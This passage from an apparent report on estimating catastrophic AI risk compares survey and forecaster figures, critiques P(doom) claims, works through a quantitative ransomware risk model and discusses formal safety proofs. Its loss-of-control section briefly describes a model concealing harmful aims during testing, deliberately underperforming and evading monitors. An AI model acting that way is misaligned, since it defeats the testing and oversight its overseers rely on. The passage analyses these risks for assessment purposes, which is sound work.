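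If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That figure fell to 12 percent if organisations and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Even then, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

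Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability of these risks and warn against inferring it. The total depends on how much the risks overlap. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but if the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than that of the likeliest risk, 21.5 percent.

### Asking forecasters

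Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute also recruits "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts exchanged arguments over four stages in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who co-wrote a summary of the AI results with the institute, reports median forecasts for a catastrophe by 2100, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median was 2.13 percent and the AI experts' was 12 percent.

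The institute now also runs a monthly panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that it had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In the panel's May and June 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. These figures are easy to misuse because "catastrophe" again means that more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, dies within five years.

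In September 2026 the institute began collecting forecasts from AI models as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four leading models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. Its launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe as 0.01 percent within twelve months, 0.47 percent by the end of 2030 and 6 percent by 2050. The definition of catastrophe, the death of at least 10 percent of humanity, is almost the same as the panel's. For 2050 the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 percent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra).

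In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the undated AI Impacts question and got a median answer of 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of the human researchers answered between 0 and 70 percent. Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as 241 independent opinions. Models learn from overlapping text, which probably includes the human survey results, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. AIRO's models can also find human forecasts when they search, so their agreement with the human panel would only weakly confirm the panel's estimates.

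| Source | Who answered | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts (mean) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | – | – |
| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
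| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Four AI models, 2026 | At least 10% of humanity dies | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | – | – | 5%, no deadline |
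| Kauk | 241 AI models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | – | – | 10%, no deadline |

### Where the gaps come from

Estimates depend most on how the outcome is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the 2026 panel gave a 2 percent chance of mass death by 2050, but a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by then. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought mass death was a hundred times more likely than extinction by 2030.

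This explains much of the gap between the Delphi study's 21.5 percent and the panel's 0.3 percent. The Delphi threshold of $100 billion is no more than the world already loses to cybercrime each year, by the estimates Anterola and colleagues used, so AI could cause that much damage without killing anyone. News reports tend to omit the dollar threshold. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), for example, described the result only as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions".

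Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate of the chance of mass death by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2100 was about six times as high, although both groups answered the same question and read each other's arguments. Self-selection can have an even larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent when the audience at a public Harvard event was asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. People who attend an event about AI extinction are probably more worried about it than most. The same may be true of people who study it for a living, so the experts' higher figures could reflect either greater knowledge or the beliefs that drew them to the field.

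The method of combining answers matters less, but it still changes the AI Impacts result by a factor of three. If three forecasters answer 0.1, 1 and 30 percent, their median is 1 percent and their mean is 10.4 percent. The median describes a typical forecaster and is the same however high the highest answer is. But a reader who thinks each of the three is equally likely to be right should put the risk at 10.4 percent, nearly all of which comes from the 30 percent answer. The Delphi study reports means and the tournament and panel report medians, which widens the gap between their results. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported the AI Impacts median as a mean.

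Forecasters also make different assumptions about how fast AI will improve. When the 2026 panel assumed slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, its median estimate of the chance of mass death by 2030 was 0.08 percent. When it assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate was 1 percent, over twelve times higher. For mass death by 2050, the estimate under fast progress was five times the estimate under slow progress.

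The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to resolve disagreement among 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. Both groups used the same definition of existential catastrophe, which covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group put the chance by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent, and neither group moved much after long discussion. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, but one of the best they found would close the gap by only about one percentage point, on average.

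Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. This outcome was broader, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that many of the sceptics expected harm to come slowly.

### The numbers that made the news

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post in full but restates the deadline as 2030, which more than doubles the implied yearly risk. Hubinger's estimate covers a shorter period but is far higher than that of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose median for the same outcome was 1.1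 percent by 2050.

Other well-known researchers backed the warning, but they didn't always mean the same thing by it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential early paper on AI safety, saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Humanity could survive such a loss of control, so he was not necessarily warning of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of doom at 10 to 20 percent. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

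The 25 percent figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has changed meaning as people repeated it. In 2023 he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Neither statement mentions extinction or gives a date. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute introduced AIRO by writing that he had estimated a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. In the institute's own tournament, AI experts thought mass death by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction, so this change in wording could make the risk of extinction look several times higher.

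Headlines can also omit the conditions attached to an estimate. In November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, wrote that "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown" the chance of humanity being "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 was about that of a coin toss. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) gives the full sentence, but the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits the condition about a slowdown.

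### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting outcomes in a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as car insurers do when they set prices. A forecaster can also calculate it from a tested theory, as astronomers use the laws of motion to predict an asteroid's path. Without either, a forecaster might still have a record of getting similar questions right. Narayanan and Kapoor find none of these for AI extinction, and conclude that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

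The critics of September 2026 mostly applied this argument to Hubinger. Shendruk called such a number "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging many baseless numbers gives another baseless number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public hears "10%" from a senior researcher and assumes it comes from evidence. He accepted that private credences can help people compare and update their beliefs, but thought it irresponsible to announce one to an audience that will mistake it for a finding.

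Some forecasters try to build a reference class. *Forecasting AI Overview* describes an approach that starts from past catastrophes and extinctions and then adjusts for what is different about AI. The adjustment is the difficult step. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) had a much easier case in natural pandemics. It counted four large ones in the past century, which implies a 33.5 percent chance of another within ten years. Six forecasters who started from this figure still gave estimates ranging from 10 to 30 percent. For AI, there is no agreement on which past events to count, so each forecaster's estimate depends mostly on the adjustment.

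The lack of a track record is harder to fix, since nobody can score a forecast of extinction. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that the usual method, setting a deadline and waiting, is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone dies. Survival is also weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, another gives 1 percent, and an observer trusts them equally. If humanity survives the decade, the observer should still give the first forecaster a 48 percent chance of having been right.

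The main reply is that people who make decisions can't avoid acting on some probability. If releasing a model would bring a benefit B and a catastrophe would cost L, release makes sense only when

p < B/L

where p is the probability of catastrophe and L and B are in the same units. A company that releases the model has acted as if p were below that limit, even if it refuses to name a number, much as SaferAI argued about capability thresholds.

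Numerical estimates also reveal disagreements that verbal statements would hide. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration might both have agreed that AI "could pose an existential risk", even though their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

These are good reasons to state a credence, but they don't make it accurate. A government that has to choose a policy this year may reasonably use a rough credence because it has nothing better. A developer that publishes an upper bound is asking other people to rely on it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies much more strongly to the developer. Harford describes planners at a mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask what form it would take, which turned out to include laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a developer with a correct estimate of total AI risk still wouldn't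 know from it which safeguard to build.

### From next year's questions to rare disasters

The main argument for trusting forecasters on AI catastrophe is that they have done well on questions that resolve within months or a few years. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of such questions. The institute cites this result as a reason to take AIRO's forecasts seriously.

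The 2022 tournament offers a partial check because some of its questions have since resolved. When the institute scored these in 2025, superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. People with better scores were not consistently more or less worried about long-run risk, so the scores don't show whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. However, the superforecasters, who gave the lowest risk figures, were also more surprised by AI's abilities, which counts slightly against their estimates.

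Accuracy on annual surveys is also weak evidence that someone can forecast a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which about half the questions were about AI benchmarks and the rest covered matters such as revenue, cyberattacks and public opinion. Benchmark scores tend to follow trends that a forecaster can extend. A catastrophe would break from the trend, so someone who always predicts that trends will continue will score very well until one happens.

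Very small probabilities are also hard to check, even on ordinary questions. A forecaster who says 1 percent when the true chance is 0.1 percent scores almost as well under a standard scoring rule as one who says 0.1 percent, so forecasters have little incentive to learn the difference. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 independent questions, all with the answer "no", to show with 95 percent confidence that events a forecaster rates at 0.1 percent happen no more often than that. Grace and colleagues concede that their survey respondents show signs of being inaccurate forecasters even on the more ordinary questions.

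AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, including incidents with thousands of deaths or equivalent economic damage. Harford thinks people might well learn something about larger risks from these smaller harms, which they can observe. That seems right for cyberattacks, which come in every size. It is less convincing for a permanent loss of control, which might have no small version for forecasters to practise on. Accuracy on short-range questions is some evidence of good judgement, but it isn't enough to establish a figure like 0.3 percent, let alone one in a million.

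### What a developer could take from these estimates

The imagined developer has to convert these forecasts into yearly rates and work out its own model's share before it can compare them with its bound of 1 in 10,000 a year. The table below divides each risk evenly among the years it covers and then among fifty models, the number in the earlier industry-wide example.

| Whose view | Outcome | All AI, per year | One of fifty equal models, per year |
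|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 75,000 |
| Four AI models, 2026 | At least 10% of humanity dies | 1 in 900 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | More than 1 in 95 | More than 1 in 4,750 |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 1 in 21 | 1 in 1,060 |

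The developer's claim holds in the first three rows and fails in the other two. But splitting the risk evenly among fifty models understates the risk from the most capable one. If that model carried a fifth of the total risk, its share of the expert panel's figure would be about 1 in 7,600, which is too high for the claim to hold. Splitting the risk evenly over time may overstate the near-term risk, since AIRO's estimate for all AI combined is only 1 in 10,000 over the next twelve months. OpenAI or Anthropic could cite that estimate in their favor, but their own models produced it.

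These figures are medians, means or, for Hubinger, a minimum, so none is an upper bound. A bound that 95 percent of experts would accept has to come from the top of the range, which was 70 percent in the AI Impacts survey, where the question set no deadline.

If the developer averaged the views instead, the result would depend mostly on how much weight it gave the most worried people. Starting from the expert panel's 1 in 75,000 per model, the average would pass 1 in 10,000 once Hubinger's 10 percent had a weight of about 44 percent. Jurkovic's even odds, which work out at roughly 1 in 320 a year for one of fifty models, would need a weight of only 3 percent. To claim 1 in 10,000 on expert opinion alone, the developer would have to be at least 97 percent sure that Jurkovic is wrong, and nothing in the forecasting record could justify that confidence.

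## Risk models that break a catastrophe into steps

An expert who gives a single figure for the risk of catastrophe has to work out privately how the catastrophe would happen. A risk model makes that reasoning explicit by giving each step a probability or quantity and combining them into a total, much as Rasmussen's study did for nuclear reactors. Touzet and colleagues point out that an AI system's capability scores are inputs to this calculation and can't replace it.

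SaferAI published a method for building these models in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out its six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI systems can do, mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
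5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a total.

For deliberate misuse, the total is

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

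### A ransomware attack in numbers

Their fully worked example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The attackers are ten-person gangs with about $1 million in resources, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data, then encrypts the company's files.

Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs by starting with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that a third were gangs of this size, and rounded down to 200. They kept the 40 percent that target companies of this size, then the 40 percent of those that both steal and encrypt data, then the 29 percent of those that get in through a software flaw. That left about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

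The number of attempts was harder to estimate because nobody records failed attacks. An estimate from the gang's working hours gave 150 a year, one from records of successful attacks gave 350, and one from a guess at how often a gang needs to get paid to stay motivated gave 400. The researchers settled on 200. The two higher figures are partly circular, because both came from dividing a number of successes by an assumed success rate of about 10 percent.

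The chance of success comes from nine steps that the gang has to complete. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps worked.

| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through the software flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find valuable files and backups | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
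| Collect the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep contact with the planted software | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

The most likely values multiply to 6.4 percent. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30 percent of victims pay roughly $550,000 each. The total without AI is therefore

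10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues compared the ransom part of this estimate with actual payments. The gangs in their model would collect about $20 million a year, which scales up to about $600 million for all affiliates. Victims paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. That is a decent match, but the check doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the estimated total.

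### What AI adds

The researchers used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, then revise the estimates after a group discussion.

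That is too much work to repeat for every scenario, so for the other eight the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The figures in the table below are the product of the simulated experts' most likely values, calculated in the same way as the baseline. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different methods.

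| Quantity | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Annual harm | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

Together, the changes in the table make the annual harm nearly six times larger, though no single change is dramatic. The human experts expected a much bigger increase, in places by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that a step succeeds were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 percent lower. A developer could therefore get a lower risk estimate by using simulated experts, which is a reason for outsiders to insist on human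 ones.

Murray and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations, each of which drew a value for every quantity from its plausible range. With the AI of late 2025, the most common total was about $103 million a year, but 5 percent of the simulations were below $9 million and 5 percent were above $1.7 billion. The $103 million is almost identical to the baseline, but this doesn't mean that AI added nothing, because when ranges are lopsided, the most likely value of a product can be far below the product of the most likely values. In these simulations the most common chance of success was 1.6 percent, whereas multiplying the most likely value for each step gives 11 percent. Comparing two risk models therefore requires checking that both report the same kind of average.

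### How the uncertainty multiplies

A simpler example shows what this does to very small probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps. For each step, the analyst's median estimate is 0.1 and the 95th percentile is 0.3. Treat each estimate as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be three times higher than the median as three times lower. The median for the whole chain is

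0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

The 95th percentile depends on whether the errors in the five estimates are related. If they are independent, an overestimate at one step will often offset an underestimate at another, and the 95th percentile is 3^√5, or about 12, times the median. If the errors are always in the same direction, they never offset each other, and the 95th percentile is 3^5, or 243, times the median.

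| Relation between the errors | 95th percentile | Confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 8,600 | 94% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1 in 1,400 | 81% |
| Fully correlated | 1 in 410 | 75% |

The true probability is as likely to be above the median of 1 in 100,000 as below it, so a developer that published the median as an upper bound would have an even chance of being wrong. Even the imagined developer's bound of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times looser, would merit just under 95 percent confidence in the best case. The developer's overall credence in a catastrophe is the mean, which is higher than the median. If the errors are independent, the mean is about 1 in 33,000, three times the median.

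The errors in an AI risk model's estimates are probably related. If an AI system is more capable than its test scores suggest, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the system deliberately underperformed, every step it helps with is easier than estimated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* names this as a cause of underestimation across all risk models, and predicts that an explicit estimate of the problem would outweigh every other quantity in the calculation. In each run of its simulations, SaferAI draws all the values from one expert. This keeps a pessimist's estimates together but doesn't capture mistakes that all the experts share.

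These simulations also measure something different from what the developer wants to claim. The range from $9 million to $1.7 billion describes uncertainty about the average annual harm, not how much worse a bad year could be than an average one. An average of $100 million a year could come from 125 attacks that cost $800,000 each, or from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. Only the $100 billion disaster would be a catastrophe, but the average is the same in both cases. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses need separate modelling and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

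### Scenarios nobody modelled

A risk model covers only the scenarios that someone put into it. SaferAI's categories of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, of which the researchers modelled nine. They favoured attacks that had been common and removed those that seemed unrealistic. That is reasonable for ransomware, where next year's attacks will mostly resemble last year's, but it's a serious weakness for catastrophes, because the worst outcomes may come from something that has never happened. SaferAI accepts that its selection favours familiar scenarios, but argues that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

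Engineers can allow for missing scenarios with a "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens in some way the model doesn't include:

total probability = 1 − (1 − modelled probability) × (1 − leak)

SaferAI set the leak, the probability of a catastrophe through scenarios outside the model, to zero for simplicity. If the modelled probability is 1 in 100,000 and the leak is 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 1,000, and further work on the modelled scenarios will hardly change it. To claim a total below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need to show that the leak is below about 9 in 100,000, and no one has a method for estimating a leak that small.

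In April 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a framework for AI based on probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's name for this kind of modelling. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, analysts start from what an AI system can do, what it knows, and what tools and access it has, then trace how each could lead to harm. This covers more ground than starting from known attacks, but it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

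To keep the work manageable, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood, each spanning orders of magnitude, in place of precise probabilities. They suggest the formula

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying a 50 percent chance that the capability exists by a 2 percent chance of misuse and a 1 percent chance that misuse leads to harm gives 1 in 10,000. But if the analyst knows each factor only to within a range whose top is ten times its bottom, the top of the product's range is a thousand times its bottom. Stating the ranges is useful because it makes the imprecision obvious, but a developer would have to multiply the top values to get a bound.

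### Test scores and adversaries

The link from benchmark scores to real attacks is one of the weakest parts of SaferAI's method. No existing benchmark covers ransom negotiation, for example, so Murray and colleagues used Cybench, on the thin grounds that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt files, which might affect the ransom. Some results also look wrong. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the harm. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but the researchers think part of the drop came from the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had.

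SaferAI chose benchmarks so that it could turn a new AI system's score into a risk estimate without another round of interviews. But once systems solve every task in a benchmark, the estimate stops rising even if their abilities keep improving.

A fixed set of numbers leaves out how people respond to one another. In the baseline, each gang collects about $2.1 million in ransom a year. With AI that solves both benchmarks, the simulated experts' figures imply about $6.5 million. Tripled profits would attract new criminals, but the experts estimated the number of gangs separately from the chance of success. SaferAI also held defences constant, although companies that lost six times as much would presumably spend more on security, and could use AI to find their own software flaws. New gangs would increase the harm and better defences would reduce it, so it isn't clear whether the model overstates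 or understates the total.

The cyber models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that determined users can still get around safeguards. A developer could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access. If its safeguards stopped nine attackers in ten, the harm from its own AI system would fall by 90 percent. Total harm worldwide would fall by less, because some of the blocked attackers would switch to a competitor's model or one with downloadable weights.

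### Many narrow questions or one broad one

Breaking a catastrophe into steps has some advantages over asking the same experts how much damage they expect next year, though it isn't obviously better overall. Narrow questions are easier to think about, and they keep everyone on the same scenario. Two experts who both answer "$500 million" to a broad question may be imagining different attacks. When experts disagree about a narrow question, such as how often a gang gains administrator rights, the analyst can see where they differ and what evidence would settle the question.

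But agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how to combine the answers. Experts might accept all nine probabilities in the ransomware table and still reject the total, because they expect criminals to reinvest their profits or governments to step in. They could account for such effects when answering a broad question, but not when estimating a single step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* partly concedes this, noting that experts often know roughly how likely an outcome is without being able to list every way of reaching it, and that any explicit list will miss some.

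The broad question probably gives a better estimate of the total when the model omits something that could change the answer severalfold, as the ransomware model does. Asking both the broad and the narrow questions would be better still. Suppose the narrow answers multiply to $260 million and the same experts, asked directly, say $1 billion. Either they expect $740 million of harm from something the model omits, or they haven't thought through their direct answer. An analyst could ask them which. Until then, a developer that wanted a cautious bound would have to use the higher figure.

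Both approaches still depend on a few people's judgement. SaferAI tested one of its expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and his field has plenty of data. Someone reviewing a model of AI takeover would have much less data to check the probabilities against.

### When there is no baseline

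For cybercrime, an analyst can use known attacks as a baseline and estimate how AI changes them. If the baseline is somewhat wrong, the estimated change may still be about right. The method fails when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which they assume doesn't happen today. Doubling zero attacks gives zero, so the analyst has to invent absolute numbers of attackers and attempts.

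Governments and terrorists have tried to make biological weapons, so analysts can describe the steps, but there are very few attacks to count. Luca Righetti (2025) started from a hypothetical experiment in which AI raises the share of science students able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. He then estimated how much this would raise the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. Such an experiment is closer to the real danger than a benchmark score, but analysts would still have to use judgement to estimate how many people would try to cause an epidemic. The historical record provides only a loose limit. By the rule of three, thirty years without such an epidemic would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 10 a year, and would be weak evidence about the rate once attackers have capable AI.

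Loss of control can't happen without AI, so it has no baseline and the marginal risk is the whole risk. SaferAI believed its method could extend to this case but had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The analyst would count running copies of an AI system and their opportunities to do harm, instead of criminals and their attempts.

The steps might be that a model develops harmful aims, conceals them during testing, gets an opportunity to act, evades monitoring, and causes irreversible damage. Developers can gather evidence on some of these steps. For example, AISI's 2026 cybersecurity challenge produced a rate of unsanctioned actions for one model in one setting. But no experiment can safely measure the last step. Errors in the estimates for different steps are also likely to be closely related, since a model that can fool its testers can probably fool its monitors. If all five steps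 had the medians and ranges from the earlier example, the 95th percentile for the whole sequence would therefore be closer to 1 in 410 than to 1 in 8,600.

### Uses that don't require a bound

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models can still help rank safeguards, much as Rasmussen's study helped rank dangers. If the estimated number of gangs is wrong by a factor of four, the total is wrong by the same factor, but the weakest point in the attack does not change.

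In the ransomware model, data collection already succeeds nine times in ten, so AI that made it certain to succeed would raise the overall chance of success by only 11 percent. AI that made running malicious code certain to succeed would double the overall chance. A developer deciding which requests to block should therefore worry more about help with running code undetected, and a company with a limited security budget should know which step AI is most likely to make easier.

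A shortcut that is fine for ranking risks can make an upper bound too low. To save the experts' time, SaferAI didn't ask them how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time. The ransomware model has four such steps. Making one of them certain would raise the attack's chance of success by at most 18 percent, but making all four certain would raise it by 71 percent.

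The assumptions in these models are also explicit, so anyone who thinks that gangs make 400 attempts a year can recalculate the total. Analysts can identify which uncertain quantity affects the result most and measure it in the next experiment.

Some of the assumptions lead to testable predictions. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks that combine theft with encryption, enough for security firms to notice. If those attacks don't increase, something in the model is wrong. The cause of any increase will be harder to establish, because AI systems and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

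## Mathematical proofs of safety

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, whereas tests cover only the cases someone runs and risk models cover only the scenarios someone thinks of. For example, a line of algebra proves that any two even numbers add up to an even number, so there is no need to check individual pairs.

Formal verification applies this idea to machines. Engineers write a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must do, and then prove that the system meets it. A computer checks every step of the proof. If a developer could do this for an AI system, with a specification that ruled out catastrophe, it could justify a far smaller bound on the risk than any amount of testing could.

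### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The best-known plan for doing this comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark are among its co-authors. The plan has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes in terms of that model
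- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would relate molecular structures to disease, the specification would require the machine to refuse dangerous sequences, and the verifier would show that the risk from each accepted sequence was below a set limit. The AI itself could remain a black box, as long as the verifier approved each output before it took effect.

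Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a ladder from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to standard and randomised ones |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failure |
| 6–7 | Runs a search that would cover every input if it continued forever |
| 8 | Does the same, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered at any time |
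| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. A bound is "sound" if the true probability can't exceed it, and a proof that failure is impossible is the special case where the bound is zero. A developer claiming a bound of 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore want level 9.

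Even a level 9 bound holds only within the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how much this matters. If a proof covers n steps, and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the probability that the system stays safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)^n

At one step an hour, a year has 8,760 steps. A bound of 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore require the chance of an error in the world model to be below about 1 in 88 million per hour, unless the developer could show that most errors were harmless. This calculation applies the argument-failure formula to a world model that may be wrong.

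World models can also be ranked by how well their accuracy has been established. A simulator that learned from data and that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have audited rank higher, followed by models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes models with such guarantees as still challenging to construct.

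### Listening to the most pessimistic theory

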